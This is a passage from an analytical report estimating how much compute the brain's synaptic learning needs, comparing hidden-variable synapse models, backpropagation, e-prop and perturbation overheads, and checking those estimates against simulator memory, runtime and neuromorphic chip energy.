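However, the gain of almost 1e7 is what synapses could achieve under favorable assumptions, namely that memories are random and unrelated and that the observer can see every synapse. Performance also falls drastically if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. *Stochastic synaptic dynamics under learning* (2025) analyzes a model in which STDP strengthens synapses on average and another process scales them back down. In this model, the scaling limits memory lifetime more than overwriting by new memories does, so protection against overwriting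 might help less than Benna and Fusi's calculation suggests.

Some critics call the cascade model and its variants too abstract. *Storing and retrieving long-term memories* (2018) describes one response, a more detailed three-layer model that accounts for a wide range of experiments but has 17 parameters. These parameters are constants that many synapses can share, so a simulator does not have to update 17 numbers at every synapse.

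### What the chain adds to the compute

Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, tested the Benna-Fusi model in artificial networks that learn from rewards. Such networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one. The researchers trained a network alternately on two simple games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit. They represented each of its weights as a chain of 30 variables, the weight itself and 29 hidden ones. Ordinary networks often failed to relearn pole balancing after training on the other game, but the network with chains relearned it quickly every time.

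The program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run with 30 times as many variables, but runtime is a poor guide to the number of operations here. After each round of a game, the network learned from 64 stored experiences. The program updated the chains once, with a time step 64 times as long, rather than once per experience. By the count used above, one update of a 30-variable chain takes 146 FLOPs per weight, which is about 2.3 FLOPs for each of the 64 weight updates.

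The runtime also includes the rest of the program's work, such as running the games and training the network, which would have been the same without the chains. Kaplanis and colleagues state that the work for the chains grows in proportion to the number of weights times the number of variables per weight.

The shortcut would not work for every chain, because it required the flow between the first two variables to be slow enough that a step 64 times as long moved only a tenth of the difference between them. If that fraction had been above 1, the values could have oscillated or become unstable.

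Carlsmith used this experiment to estimate, with great uncertainty, that the Benna-Fusi model needs 2 to 30 times the compute of a model with one number per synapse. The table shows the compute a 30-variable chain would need in a brain with 1e14 synapses, at one spike per second.

| When the simulator updates the chain | FLOPs per synapse per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 64 spikes | 2.3 | 2.3e14 |
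| Once per spike | 146 | 1.5e16 |
| 100 times a second | 14,600 | 1.5e18 |
| 100 times a second for the first variable, and a quarter as often for each later one | About 670 | 6.7e16 |

In the last row, each variable takes a quarter as much compute as the one before it because it changes a quarter as fast. The first variable takes up to 500 FLOPs per second, the second 125, and the third about 31. The total barely changes whether the chain has 12 variables or 30, so the compute depends much more on how many hidden variables are fast than on how many there are. In davidad's estimate, by contrast, all ten variables are fast.

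It is also unclear how useful the chains are outside simple tasks. When Kaplanis and colleagues tried them in larger networks on Atari video games, the networks had difficulty matching ordinary ones. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) later reported a more encouraging result from a system that combines similar chains with a method for predicting future events. Ordinary networks did not match it at controlling a simulated humanoid body, even when they had more parameters. This suggests that the chains do more than add storage, but the larger networks also lacked the prediction method, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the chains.

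### Postponing updates until the next spike

A synapse's strength affects the receiving neuron only when a spike arrives, so a simulator does not need to update the synapse at every time step if it can calculate the change since the last spike. Whether that calculation takes only a few operations depends on the equations that govern the synapse's hidden variables.

Suppose a variable loses 1% of its value every ten milliseconds. To find its value after a second, a program could multiply by 0.99 a hundred times, or it could calculate 0.99 to the power of 100, which is about 0.366, and multiply once. A formula like this, which gives the later value directly, is called a closed-form solution.

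Coupled variables can have closed-form solutions too, if each one's rate of change is just a weighted sum of the others, as in the Benna-Fusi chain. Ten such variables can be rewritten as ten combinations that each decay independently. If all synapses use the same constants, they can also share the decay factors, as the traces in STDP do. For each synapse, the program then needs:

- about 20 FLOPs to work out the strength when a spike arrives
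- about 20 FLOPs to record each change in strength.

With one arriving spike and two changes per second, this comes to 60 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 6e15 FLOP/s for the brain. Updating the same ten-variable chain 100 times a second would take 4.6e17 FLOP/s, almost 80 times as much.

Nonlinear variables usually have no formula that gives their later values directly, for example when the rate of change depends on two variables multiplied together or when a molecule switches on only above some threshold. *Allee Synaptic Plasticity and Memory* (2025) presents a nonlinear model in which a synapse can oscillate or settle into one of several stable states, unlike the linear models used for comparison. A simulator might have to update such a synapse step by step to determine which state it ends up in.

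A simulator can still wait for a spike and then do all the missed steps at once. Bautembach, Oikonomidis and Argyros (2021) call this lazy plasticity in *Even Faster SNN Simulation with Lazy+Event-driven Plasticity and Shared Atomics*. It greatly reduces memory traffic because the program reads and writes each synapse once instead of at every step. For a network of a billion synapses running in real time, they calculate that updating every plastic synapse at every step would require moving 96 terabytes per second, while a V100 GPU can move about 0.7. But the number of computations stays the same, because the program still computes every step. It can skip steps only if the equations for the synapse's state have a closed-form solution.

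Learning rules can also require information that changes between spikes, such as the receiving neuron's voltage. In *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules*, Stapmanns, Hahne and colleagues (2020) stored the history of this voltage and had each synapse process it when the next spike arrived. One rule required only the voltage around the receiving neuron's spikes, but another required the full history because it responds to an error signal that never quite disappears. The second rule is inherently less efficient, though compressing the history narrowed the gap.

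Even nonlinear variables may not need constant updates if they settle soon after a spike. Suppose davidad's ten variables change for 100 milliseconds after each spike and then stop. A simulator would need only ten updates per spike, or 100 FLOPs at one FLOP per variable per update, which is at the top of Marblestone's range. If spikes in the receiving neuron also disturb the variables, the total doubles to 200 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 2e16 FLOP/s.

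Synapses may or may not settle between spikes. If 20 synapses share a compartment and each receives one spike per second, a spike reaches the compartment every 50 milliseconds on average, so the variables might never stop changing. But the 20 synapses would then also share one set of variables, so 1,000 FLOPs per second for the compartment would be only 50 FLOPs per second per synapse. Davidad's full figure requires every synapse to have its own variables that stay active almost all the time.

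### Molecular machinery and ion channels

Richards told Open Philanthropy that the molecular machinery in a synapse may do little more than maintain a single weight. His example is the postsynaptic density, a dense cluster of proteins on the receiving side. Molecules break down and drift away, so a synapse needs machinery to keep its strength constant. A computer gets the same result by storing a number, which takes no FLOPs. The complexity of the machinery is therefore weak evidence of how much compute a model needs.

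In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, Kording says he thinks the brain is probably optimizing its ion channels as well as its synapses. He argues that to adjust a synapse usefully, the brain has to work out how the synapse contributes to the neuron's firing. It could learn how to adjust the ion channels in the neuron's membrane from the same calculation, with no extra work. Ion channels also affect how the signals from different synapses combine.

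Adjusting the channels might require no extra work from the brain, but a simulator would have to store and update a number for each one. If there were 100 channels for every synapse, the brain would have 1e16 of them. At 3 FLOPs per update, updating every channel once per second would take 3e16 FLOP/s, and updating them 100 times per second would take 3e18 FLOP/s.

Kording also says the count could be much lower, because some molecules reach equilibrium so quickly that a model can replace them with their average state. This works only within a small region, because different parts of a neuron can behave differently. He suspects a model would need to divide each neuron into pieces about ten microns long, which means hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces per neuron. If each of 1e11 neurons had 1,000 pieces, and each piece had ten types of channel, a model would need 1e15 numbers instead of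 1e16. Updating each number once per second, at 3 FLOPs per update, would then take 3e15 FLOP/s.

His own high-end estimate for the whole brain is 1e20 multiplications per second. He starts with 1e15 for a simple count of spikes through synapses, then multiplies by 1e5, assuming that each neuron is like a three-layer network that trains itself internally. He treats this as one end of a range spanning roughly ten orders of magnitude and says it is unclear where the brain falls. There is little direct evidence on whether the brain tunes its channels this way, because current methods are very bad at measuring changes in them.

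Recent models with several timescales tend to use far fewer variables than davidad suggests. *ChronoPlastic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) gives synapses a fast trace and a slow one, and compares the slow one to chemical changes in proteins or structural changes in the synapse. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Iatropoulos and colleagues in which a synapse's strength is the product of several internal factors. With two factors, calculating the strength takes one extra multiplication. These models show that a few variables can represent more than one timescale, but they are weak evidence about how many a real synapse uses, because modelers have good reasons to keep their models simple.

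### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Benna and Fusi propose a test of their model. An experimenter would strengthen and weaken a synapse in random order, at least 1,000 times, and measure how long its strength continues to reflect earlier values. This influence fades very slowly in their model, in proportion to the logarithm of time, and drops much more steeply in models with faster forgetting. At the ten changes per minute they assume in a simulation, 1,000 changes would take 100 minutes. The hard part is keeping strengthening and weakening in balance, and they warn that calibrating this could take as long as the experiment.

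A positive result would be good evidence for slow hidden variables. But slow variables take little compute, so the result would not show whether davidad or Byrnes is closer to the truth. Experimenters would need to look for fast variables to find that out. They could take synapses with the same strength but different recent histories, give them the same spikes, and see whether they change differently. They could then shift the spikes ten milliseconds at a time to find out how finely a model has to follow the hidden state. They would have to do this at natural calcium levels and firing rates, since both can change which learning rule appears.

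Researchers could fit models with different numbers of hidden variables to some recordings of synaptic changes and test them on the rest. If three linear variables predicted the changes as well as ten nonlinear ones, a simulator could postpone the updates, and learning would take about 18 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 1.8e15 FLOP/s for the brain. If accurate predictions required ten nonlinear variables that kept changing between spikes, davidad's 1e17 FLOP/s would be a reasonable minimum for reproducing what synapses do.

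Byrnes could still reply that the brain's learning algorithm doesn't need all this detail. To test that, researchers would have to train networks using each model on the same tasks and see whether the networks with simpler synapses learn as much from the same experience and retain it as long.

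## Adding the cost of error signals sent through the network

A learning rule that uses only the activity of the two neurons at a synapse doesn't take into account whether changing the synapse will improve behavior. A given synapse in a violinist's brain may be many neurons away from the muscles of the hand. When the violinist plays a wrong note, working out how much each synapse contributed to the mistake is the credit assignment problem. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to identifying which moves contributed most to winning or losing a game of chess.

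A three-factor rule adds a reward signal, but if every synapse receives the same signal, it carries no information about which synapses caused the wrong note. Artificial networks solve this problem by calculating a separate error signal for each unit. If the brain does something similar, an estimate may have to include the compute for these signals as well as for changing the synapses.

### Counting the operations in a backward pass

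Engineers train most artificial networks with backpropagation, which runs the network forward, compares the output with the right answer, and then works backward through the layers to compute an error signal for each unit. This signal is the amount by which a small increase in the unit's value would raise the final error.

Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and therefore 1e6 weights. For each example, the program does the following:

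1. In the forward pass, it multiplies each input by each of its weights and adds the result to the right output. This takes 2 FLOPs per weight.
2. To pass the error back, it multiplies each output's error signal by each weight and adds the result to the error signal of the input on the other end. This takes another 2 FLOPs per weight.
3. To find the weight changes, it multiplies each output's error signal by each input and adds the product to a running total for that weight. This also takes 2 FLOPs per weight.

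For instance, if an output has an error signal of 0.2 and a weight of 0.5 connects it to an input of 3, step 2 adds 0.1 to the input's error signal. Step 3 adds 0.6 to the weight's total, so lowering the weight slightly would reduce the error.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the backward pass. The layer takes 2e6 FLOPs to run on one example and 6e6 to train on it. Training therefore takes three times as much compute as the forward pass alone, so the learning overhead is 2. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, uses the same figures for language models, with 2 FLOPs per weight per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

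Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing, finds that the backward pass takes one to three times as much compute as the forward pass, depending on the network. The ratio is one for the first layer, because there are no earlier units to receive an error signal. It is near three when a program updates the weights after only a few examples, because applying the changes then takes a significant share of the work.

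The overhead can stay at 2 even without saving up experiences in large batches, which a brain presumably does not do. Applying the weight changes in a separate step would raise the overhead to 3, but the program can avoid that step by scaling each unit's error signal to the desired size of the changes and adding the products in step 3 directly to the weights.

### Reconciling the factors of two, three and six

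Carlsmith lists backpropagation at about twice the compute of a static network, an overhead of 1, because the backward pass takes roughly as much compute as the forward pass. The count for a single layer suggests that his figure is slightly too low, because the backward pass consists of two calculations that each take as much compute as the forward pass.

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019), Pearlmutter chose his factor of two because backpropagation and other methods that work at large scale have roughly this overhead. The factor could mean that learning adds twice the compute for signaling, which exactly matches the count for one layer, or that learning doubles the total, which matches Carlsmith. Pearlmutter also found it fairly reasonable to allow 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse and then apply his factor of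 two. At 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, that comes to 3e16 FLOP/s on the first reading and 2e16 FLOP/s on the second.

His worst case of six comes from automatic differentiation, a technique that turns a program for calculating a result into one that also calculates how the result depends on every input. Backpropagation is a special case of this technique. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey Pearlmutter co-wrote, puts the total at less than six times the operations of the original program, and typically two to three times. These multiples include running the original program, so the added operations are less than five times the original number, and typically one to two times.

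The survey also reports a timing test of the method on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. With 50 variables, the method took 1.96 times as long as the formula alone. The operation count suggests that the ratio was closer to two than three because most of the work in the formula is multiplying variables by fixed constants, and a program that never adjusts the constants can skip step 3. A network that learns has to adjust its weights, so it needs step 3 as well.

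| Source of the figure | Total compute relative to signaling | Learning overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, backward pass costs the same as forward | 2 | 1 |
| Operation count for one layer | 3 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, small batches | 4 | 3 |
| Automatic differentiation, worst case | Just under 6 | Just under 5 |

### Applying the count to spikes

All these figures assume that the forward pass uses every weight, as it does in most artificial networks. But the standard brain estimate counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. An error signal might have to pass through every synapse, including silent ones, so the backward pass might use more synapses than the forward pass.

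In a brain with 1e14 synapses that each receive one spike per second, signaling takes 1e14 FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per spike. Sending error signals back through every synapse once takes 2e14 FLOP. Changing the synapses' strengths takes about 1 FLOP per spike, or 1e14 FLOP/s, because the program can add the receiving neuron's error signal directly to each synapse that carried a spike. With one backward pass per second, learning takes 3e14 FLOP/s, an overhead of 3 times the compute for signaling. With ten passes per second the overhead is 21, and with one every millisecond it is about 2,000. An overhead of 2 or 3 therefore depends on an assumption about how often the brain sends error signals, which nobody has measured.

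On the other hand, the brain may send its error signals as ordinary spikes through its synapses. The standard estimate multiplies all the brain's synapses by their average firing rate, so it would already include those spikes. Learning would then add only the 1 FLOP per spike for changing synaptic strengths, for an overhead of 1. Adding a whole backward pass would count the error signals twice.

### Learning by trial and error

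Perturbation methods don't use error signals. The program makes small random changes to the network, keeps those that lead to reward and discards those that lead to punishment. Richards compares this to a game of "hotter" and "colder". This method skips step 2, so each trial takes about 4 FLOPs per weight instead of 6, plus the compute for the random numbers. Carlsmith estimates that the total compute is less than twice a static network's.

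In a spiking model, the program can use 1 FLOP to record a neuron's random nudge at each synapse that receives a spike, and 2 more at each synapse to apply the reward. With one reward per second, the overhead is about 3.

The disadvantage is that the network needs many more trials. Suppose the program nudges 1,000 neurons at once and each has the same size of effect on the reward. The effects of the other 999 add up to noise about 32 times as large as any one neuron's effect. Averaging over about 1,000 trials reduces the noise to the size of that effect. Training the layer this way would take about 4,000 FLOPs per weight to learn roughly what one backward pass computes with 6.

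The number of trials grows with the number of neurons. At one trial per second, the 1e11 trials needed for 1e11 neurons would take more than 3,000 years. A brain could need far fewer trials if it changed only a small group of neurons for each task, but it would first have to find the right group.

Perturbation's low overhead in FLOP/s is relevant only if people get enough trials in a lifetime to learn this way. If they don't, perturbation can't explain human learning.

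### Using the curvature of the error

Backpropagation finds the slope of the error, which shows whether to raise or lower each weight. Second-order methods also use the curvature (how the slope changes as the weights change) to help determine how far to move, so they can reach a good solution in fewer steps.

The effect of changing one weight depends on all the others. A layer with 1e6 weights has 1e6 slopes but 1e12 curvatures, one for each pair of weights. Just multiplying the table of curvatures by the slopes takes 2e12 FLOPs, while training the layer on one example with backpropagation takes 6e6. For 1e14 synapses, the table would have 1e28 entries, and multiplying it by the slopes would take 2e28 FLOPs.

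Engineers can get some of the benefit with much less compute. The survey of automatic differentiation describes a 1994 method by Pearlmutter that finds the curvature in one chosen direction, with compute that grows only in proportion to the number of weights. A brain could in principle use such partial information without an enormous overhead.

But there is little reason to think the brain uses second-order learning. Marblestone had not seen any proposals for how the brain could implement it when Carlsmith consulted him. Paul Christiano, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought it extremely implausible that the brain learns this way, given its physiology.

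### Learning in networks with loops

The brain's neurons form loops, so the signal from a spike can pass through the same neurons several times and affect behavior long after the spike occurs. Engineers usually train artificial networks with loops using backpropagation through time. They treat each time step as a separate layer, run the network to the end of the task, and then send error signals back through all the steps.

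The operation count per step is the same as before, but the program has to store the state of every neuron at every step. A brain model with 1e11 neurons and millisecond steps would accumulate 1e14 numbers per second, which equals its number of synapses. It would also have to wait until the end of the task to start learning. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, consider it very unlikely that the brain does this.

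Real-time recurrent learning avoids the wait by keeping a running record of how every weight has affected every neuron. In a fully connected network of 1,000 neurons, the record holds 1e9 numbers, and updating each one requires 1,000 others, so the compute per step grows as the fourth power of the number of neurons.

Bellec and colleagues proposed a compromise called e-prop. Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace of its influence on the receiving neuron, and each neuron gets its own learning signal based on the network's current errors. The synapse's change is the product of its trace and the receiving neuron's learning signal. The method includes effects that persist inside the receiving neuron, such as a slow change in its firing threshold, but leaves out effects that reach the output later through other neurons.

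The table compares the methods for a fully connected network of 1,000 neurons on a two-second task, with steps of 1 millisecond.

| Method | FLOPs for learning per step | Numbers stored for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | 4e6 | 2e6, and more for longer tasks |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 2e12 | 1e9 |
| E-prop | 5e6 | 2e6 |
| *For comparison: running the network* | 2e6 | |

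The e-prop row uses the simplest neurons in the model. Each synapse uses 5 FLOPs per step to multiply the sending neuron's trace by a measure of how close the receiving neuron is to firing, smooth the result over time, multiply it by the learning signal and add it to a running total.

#### How well e-prop learns

Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on recognizing speech sounds from 630 speakers, and it was nearly as accurate as backpropagation through time. They also tested it on a task from rodent experiments, in which an animal sees cues on its left and right as it runs down a track and must then turn toward the side that had more. The network received learning signals only in the last 150 milliseconds of each 2,250-millisecond trial, well after the cues. It still learned the task, though somewhat more slowly than with backpropagation through time.

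When the researchers put extra layers of neurons between the network and its output, one version of e-prop failed at the same task because those layers cut off the effects it can track. Backpropagation through time still succeeded. *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that e-prop also gets worse when feedback connections are sparse, as they are in the brain. E-prop is therefore good evidence that a network can learn some difficult tasks without sending errors back through time, but weaker evidence that all of the brain's learning can work this way.

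#### What e-prop would take in a brain

Bellec and colleagues point out that e-prop's compute grows in proportion to the number of synapses, as does the compute for running the network. This is true if the program updates every synapse at every step. With 1e14 synapses and millisecond steps, e-prop would take 5e17 FLOP/s. If we count signaling compute only for spikes, signaling takes 1e14 FLOP/s, and e-prop would take 5,000 times as much.

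Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, rewrote the method so that the program updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, using the stored history of the receiving neuron. This version learned as well as the original on two of the original tasks and ran on networks of up to 2 million neurons. As with lazy plasticity, delaying the arithmetic does not by itself remove it. If the program has to work through the 100 milliseconds after each spike, at 5 FLOPs per millisecond, it uses 500 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, for an overhead of 500.

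Omitting the smoothing step would save more compute. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues found that this improved learning in one task. Without smoothing, the sending neuron's trace decays at a known rate, and everything else depends only on the receiving neuron. The program could therefore keep one running total for each neuron, and each synapse would need only about 3 FLOPs per spike. If each neuron calculated its learning signal from ten output errors every millisecond, this and its other updates would take about 30 FLOPs each time, or 3e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. The total for synapses and neurons would be 3.3e15 FLOP/s, an overhead of 33.

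### Richards's argument for backpropagation-like scaling

Richards told Open Philanthropy that he favors the hypothesis that the compute for learning in the brain scales as it does in backpropagation, in proportion to the number of neurons and synapses. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. People can learn many tasks that did not exist while humans were evolving, so evolution is unlikely to have hardwired these skills.
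2. They learn them from comparatively little data.
3. Perturbation methods would need more data than this.
4. The brain therefore probably uses something more powerful, with compute that scales like backpropagation.

The first premise is true of skills like reading and driving, but evolution may still have built much of what the brain needs to learn them. Zador told Open Philanthropy that much of what matters for intelligence is wired into the brain. He notes that mice are hard to teach unless the training fits their natural ways of learning. If learning to read only requires adjusting a small part of an existing system, perturbation would need far fewer trials than calculated for 1e11 neurons.

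The second premise is also a problem for backpropagation. Carlsmith notes that training the best AI systems seems inefficient compared with how people learn. People may start with better wiring, or they may have a better learning algorithm, which could take more compute or less. Their efficiency is good evidence against pure trial and error, but not evidence for backpropagation in particular.

Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't determine how large the overhead is. The compute needed to send errors back is proportional to the number of synapses whether they are sent once per second or every millisecond, but the overhead is 3 in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

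If Richards's best guess of an order of magnitude for learning means 10 extra FLOPs per spike through a synapse, that is five times the overhead of backpropagation in an artificial network. In the spiking example, it would be enough for slightly more than four backward passes per second.

### Whether the brain sends error signals

Zador is skeptical of the proposals for how the brain might implement backpropagation, and many researchers share some of his doubts. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists three long-standing objections: backpropagation needs coordination across the whole network, communication over long distances, and backward connections for errors whose strengths match those of the forward connections. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that the backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass finishes, and that the network has to store its activity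 in the meantime.

Some of these requirements are less strict than they appear. In one version of e-prop, the connections that carry errors back have random, fixed strengths, and the network still learns. But the models easiest to reconcile with biology tend to be less capable, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware.

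The best direct evidence comes from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in February 2026. Researchers usually cannot tell whether a neuron is receiving the right error signal, because they do not know how that neuron affects behavior. Francioni and colleagues set that effect themselves by connecting two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern toward a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse received a reward when the pattern reached the target.

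Six mice learned the task. The researchers compared activity in each neuron's distant dendrites with activity near its cell body. When the pattern was moving toward the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than the cell bodies would predict, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. When the pattern moved away, these differences reversed. A single reward signal sent to every neuron would have affected both groups in the same way. When the researchers used light to activate cells that inhibit the dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

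This is strong evidence against the view that neurons receive only a shared reward signal, but weaker evidence for backpropagation. The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, while the signals in standard backpropagation represent the error itself. The researchers do not know where the signals come from, and they say the dendrites might help perform the task from moment to moment as well as, or instead of, changing synapses. The effects were also modest. Using the difference between dendrites and cell bodies, a program correctly predicted whether a trial would succeed 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

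*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) presents a model of how ordinary circuits could produce such signals. In the model, each neuron's dendrites compare excitation from higher layers with inhibition from nearby cells, and the difference serves as the neuron's error signal. The model can assign credit across several layers. If the brain works this way, its error signals arrive through normal synapses, and the standard estimate already includes most of the compute for them.

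### The overhead for each hypothesis

The table assumes 1e14 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, and 1 FLOP per spike for signaling. The figure for local rules comes from the counts for STDP and three-factor rules.

| Hypothesis about learning | Learning overhead |
|---|---|
| Error signals travel as ordinary spikes | 1 |
| Random perturbation, one reward per second | 3 |
| Separate backward pass once per second | 3 |
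| Local rules, with at most a shared reward signal | 6 to 7 |
| Richards's best guess | About 10 |
| Separate backward pass ten times per second | 21 |
| E-prop, one calculation per spike | 33 |
| Backpropagation through time, every millisecond | 2,000 |
| E-prop, every synapse every millisecond | 5,000 |
| Full second-order method, one step per second | At least 2e14 |
| Real-time recurrent learning, every millisecond | 2e17 |

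The last two figures are better treated as reasons to reject the hypotheses behind them than as compute to add to the estimate. A full second-order method would require the brain to keep track of 1e28 numbers, and real-time recurrent learning would require 1e25, but the brain has only 1e14 synapses to store them in.

Among the other hypotheses, whether the brain uses backpropagation affects the compute estimate less than the long dispute about it might suggest. Even if Zador is right that it does not, the local rules he prefers would take more compute than error signals sent as ordinary spikes. The overhead reaches a factor of thousands only if a model has to update error signals or eligibility traces at every synapse each millisecond. Francioni and colleagues found signals specific to each neuron, and a model would need only 1e11 of these, one per neuron. Updating them every millisecond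 at 1 FLOP each would take 1e14 FLOP/s, the same as signaling, though calculating what each signal should be could take more.

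## Checking the count against simulators, chips and brain energy

The overheads so far come from counting operations on paper. Programmers and engineers have also built simulators and chips with synapses that learn, and measured how much memory, time and energy the learning takes. The brain's own energy use offers another check, because a process that uses very little energy might be doing very little computing. An estimator has to convert all these figures to FLOPs, and most of the uncertainty is in the conversion.

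### Memory for each synapse

In a paper on simulating the sleeping and waking cortex, Pastorelli, Capone and colleagues (2019) list what their simulator, DPSNN, stores for each synapse. A synapse with a fixed strength takes 12 bytes: 8 to identify the two neurons it joins, 2 for its weight, 1 for the delay before a signal arrives and 1 for its type. Switching on plasticity adds 8 bytes. Four record when the synapse was last active, and four hold a smoothed total of recent STDP changes, which the program applies to the weights once per second.

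For 1e14 synapses, plasticity raises storage from 1.2e15 bytes (1,200 terabytes) to 2e15 bytes. The learning overhead is therefore 0.67 in memory, compared with 6 in arithmetic for the usual form of STDP.

A simulator also has to move this data between memory and processor. Suppose it reads a synapse's whole record each time a spike arrives and, if the synapse can learn, writes back the 10 bytes that may have changed. The table compares the three resources for 1e14 synapses, each receiving one spike per second. The last column uses the V100 graphics processor, which does about 1e14 FLOP/s. The version Bautembach and colleagues used has 16 gigabytes of memory and can move about 0.7 terabytes per second.

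| Resource | Fixed strengths | With STDP | Learning overhead | V100s needed with STDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1e14 FLOP/s | 7e14 FLOP/s | 6 | 7 |
| Memory traffic | 1.2e15 bytes/s | 3e15 bytes/s | 1.5 | 4,300 |
| Storage | 1.2e15 bytes | 2e15 bytes | 0.67 | 125,000 |

A machine with enough V100s to store these synapses could do about 1e19 FLOP/s, roughly 18,000 times what signaling and STDP require together. The 8 extra bytes would affect the size of this machine much more than the 6 extra FLOPs. The FLOP estimate could still be right, but someone who bought only enough V100s to meet it would have far too little memory for the synapses.

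The 8 bytes reflect how DPSNN works, and other programs could use fewer. If a program keeps STDP traces for each neuron instead of each synapse, it needs only 2e11 traces, or about 1e12 bytes at 4 bytes each. Hidden synaptic state takes much more memory. At 4 bytes per variable, davidad's ten variables would bring the total to 5.2e15 bytes, and a Benna-Fusi chain with 29 hidden variables would bring it to 1.3e16. The dispute over how often these variables update, whether once an hour or 100 times a second, dominates the FLOP estimate but doesn't affect storage.

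### Why a program has to store learned weights

Fixed weights may need almost no storage if a program regenerates them when needed, as Izhikevich's did. A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, so a program can generate connections and their weights when a spike arrives, discard them after use, and generate the same ones next time. GeNN, a simulator that Bautembach and colleagues compared with their own, has an option that generates connections this way.

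Regeneration replaces memory with arithmetic. If generating a synapse took 20 operations, doing so at every spike would take 2e15 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses, more than three times as much as STDP. (The 20 is a made-up figure.)

A learned weight depends on everything that has happened to the synapse, so no short formula can reproduce it. The program would have to start from the original weight and replay every change. After a year at one spike per second, that would mean replaying about 3e7 spikes at 6 FLOPs each, or 2e8 FLOPs, every time it needed the weight, so storing the weight is far easier. If synapses did not grow or disappear, the program could still regenerate the list of which neurons connect and store only the 10 bytes that change.

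Learning would therefore add memory that a FLOP count doesn't include. In a simulator that regenerates synaptic data instead of storing it, the memory for synapses would rise from almost nothing to about 1e15 bytes. In a simulator that already stores everything, it might rise by two-thirds or less.

DPSNN has run networks with more than 70 billion synapses, but Pastorelli and colleagues kept plasticity off in those runs. At 12 bytes per synapse, 70 billion synapses take 840 gigabytes of memory, and plasticity would have raised this to 1.4 terabytes. The runs are good evidence that a program can simulate signaling at that scale, but they did not test learning.

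### Running time

Arithmetic usually does not take up most of a simulation's running time, so timing the simulation with plasticity off and then on is not a reliable way to measure the learning overhead.

DPSNN processed 2.3e9 to 4.1e9 spikes through synapses per second. It ran on up to 1,024 processor cores, each running at 2.4 billion cycles per second. If it used all the cores to reach those speeds, each spike through a synapse took 600 to 1,100 cycles, even though adding a weight to a neuron's voltage takes one operation. Some of those cycles went to updating neurons and exchanging messages.

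In *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021) investigated what slows NEST down. In all but their largest runs, NEST spent most of its time delivering spikes that had already reached the right part of the computer. A neuron's synapses and their targets are scattered through memory, so the processor keeps waiting for data. They changed how the program fetches this data and cut the running time by up to half, without changing the simulated network. Their simulations also left out plasticity.

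Suppose that delivering a spike takes 600 cycles, mostly spent waiting, and STDP adds six operations on data the processor has already fetched. The simulation would run about 1% slower, but its arithmetic would increase sevenfold, from one operation to seven. An estimator who took the 1% as the learning overhead would underestimate it by a factor of 600.

Timing a simulator can also overstate how much computation learning needs. Bautembach and colleagues calculated their figure of 96 terabytes per second for a network in which 40% of a billion synapses can learn, each synapse takes 12 bytes, and the program reads and writes it 10,000 times per simulated second. Postponing the updates until the next spike made plasticity five times faster, although the program did the same computations. Skipping the steps in which nothing happened made it another six times faster. Learning therefore took 30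 times longer in the original version than in the final one, for the same rule in the same network.

In their tests, the program initially postponed up to 64 steps at a time. Raising the limit to 128 made it only about 15% faster, because the computations themselves had begun to take up most of the time.

A program's running time limits its operation count to what the processor could do in that time. But when each spike takes hundreds of cycles, this limit is too high to distinguish an STDP rule that takes 6 FLOPs from one that takes 100.

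### Energy on neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips have dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses and usually keep the weights close to them. They are a better check on the count than ordinary computers because less of their time and energy goes to fetching distant data.

The best-known comparison is for Loihi, Intel's research chip. *An Inference and Learning Engine for Spiking Neural Networks in Computational RAM* (2020) lists Loihi's energy use as 23.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike operation at a synapse and 120 picojoules per STDP update. It also gives figures for its own proposed design, which computes inside the memory.

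| Design | Energy per spike operation | Energy per STDP update | Ratio of energies | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi | 23.6 pJ | 120 pJ | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| In-memory design | 0.14 pJ | 0.33 pJ | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Loihi's learning overhead in energy is about 5 with one update per spike and about 10 with two, as in the paper count. The count for STDP gave an overhead of 6 in arithmetic. This is fairly good evidence that the count is not wrong by a factor of a hundred for the rule it describes. It is not evidence that the brain uses this rule, because Intel's engineers chose what the chip would compute.

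The in-memory design's lower ratio is harder to interpret because its figure for a spike operation is for 1-bit weights, while its STDP updates use 10 bits.

#### Comparing figures from different chips

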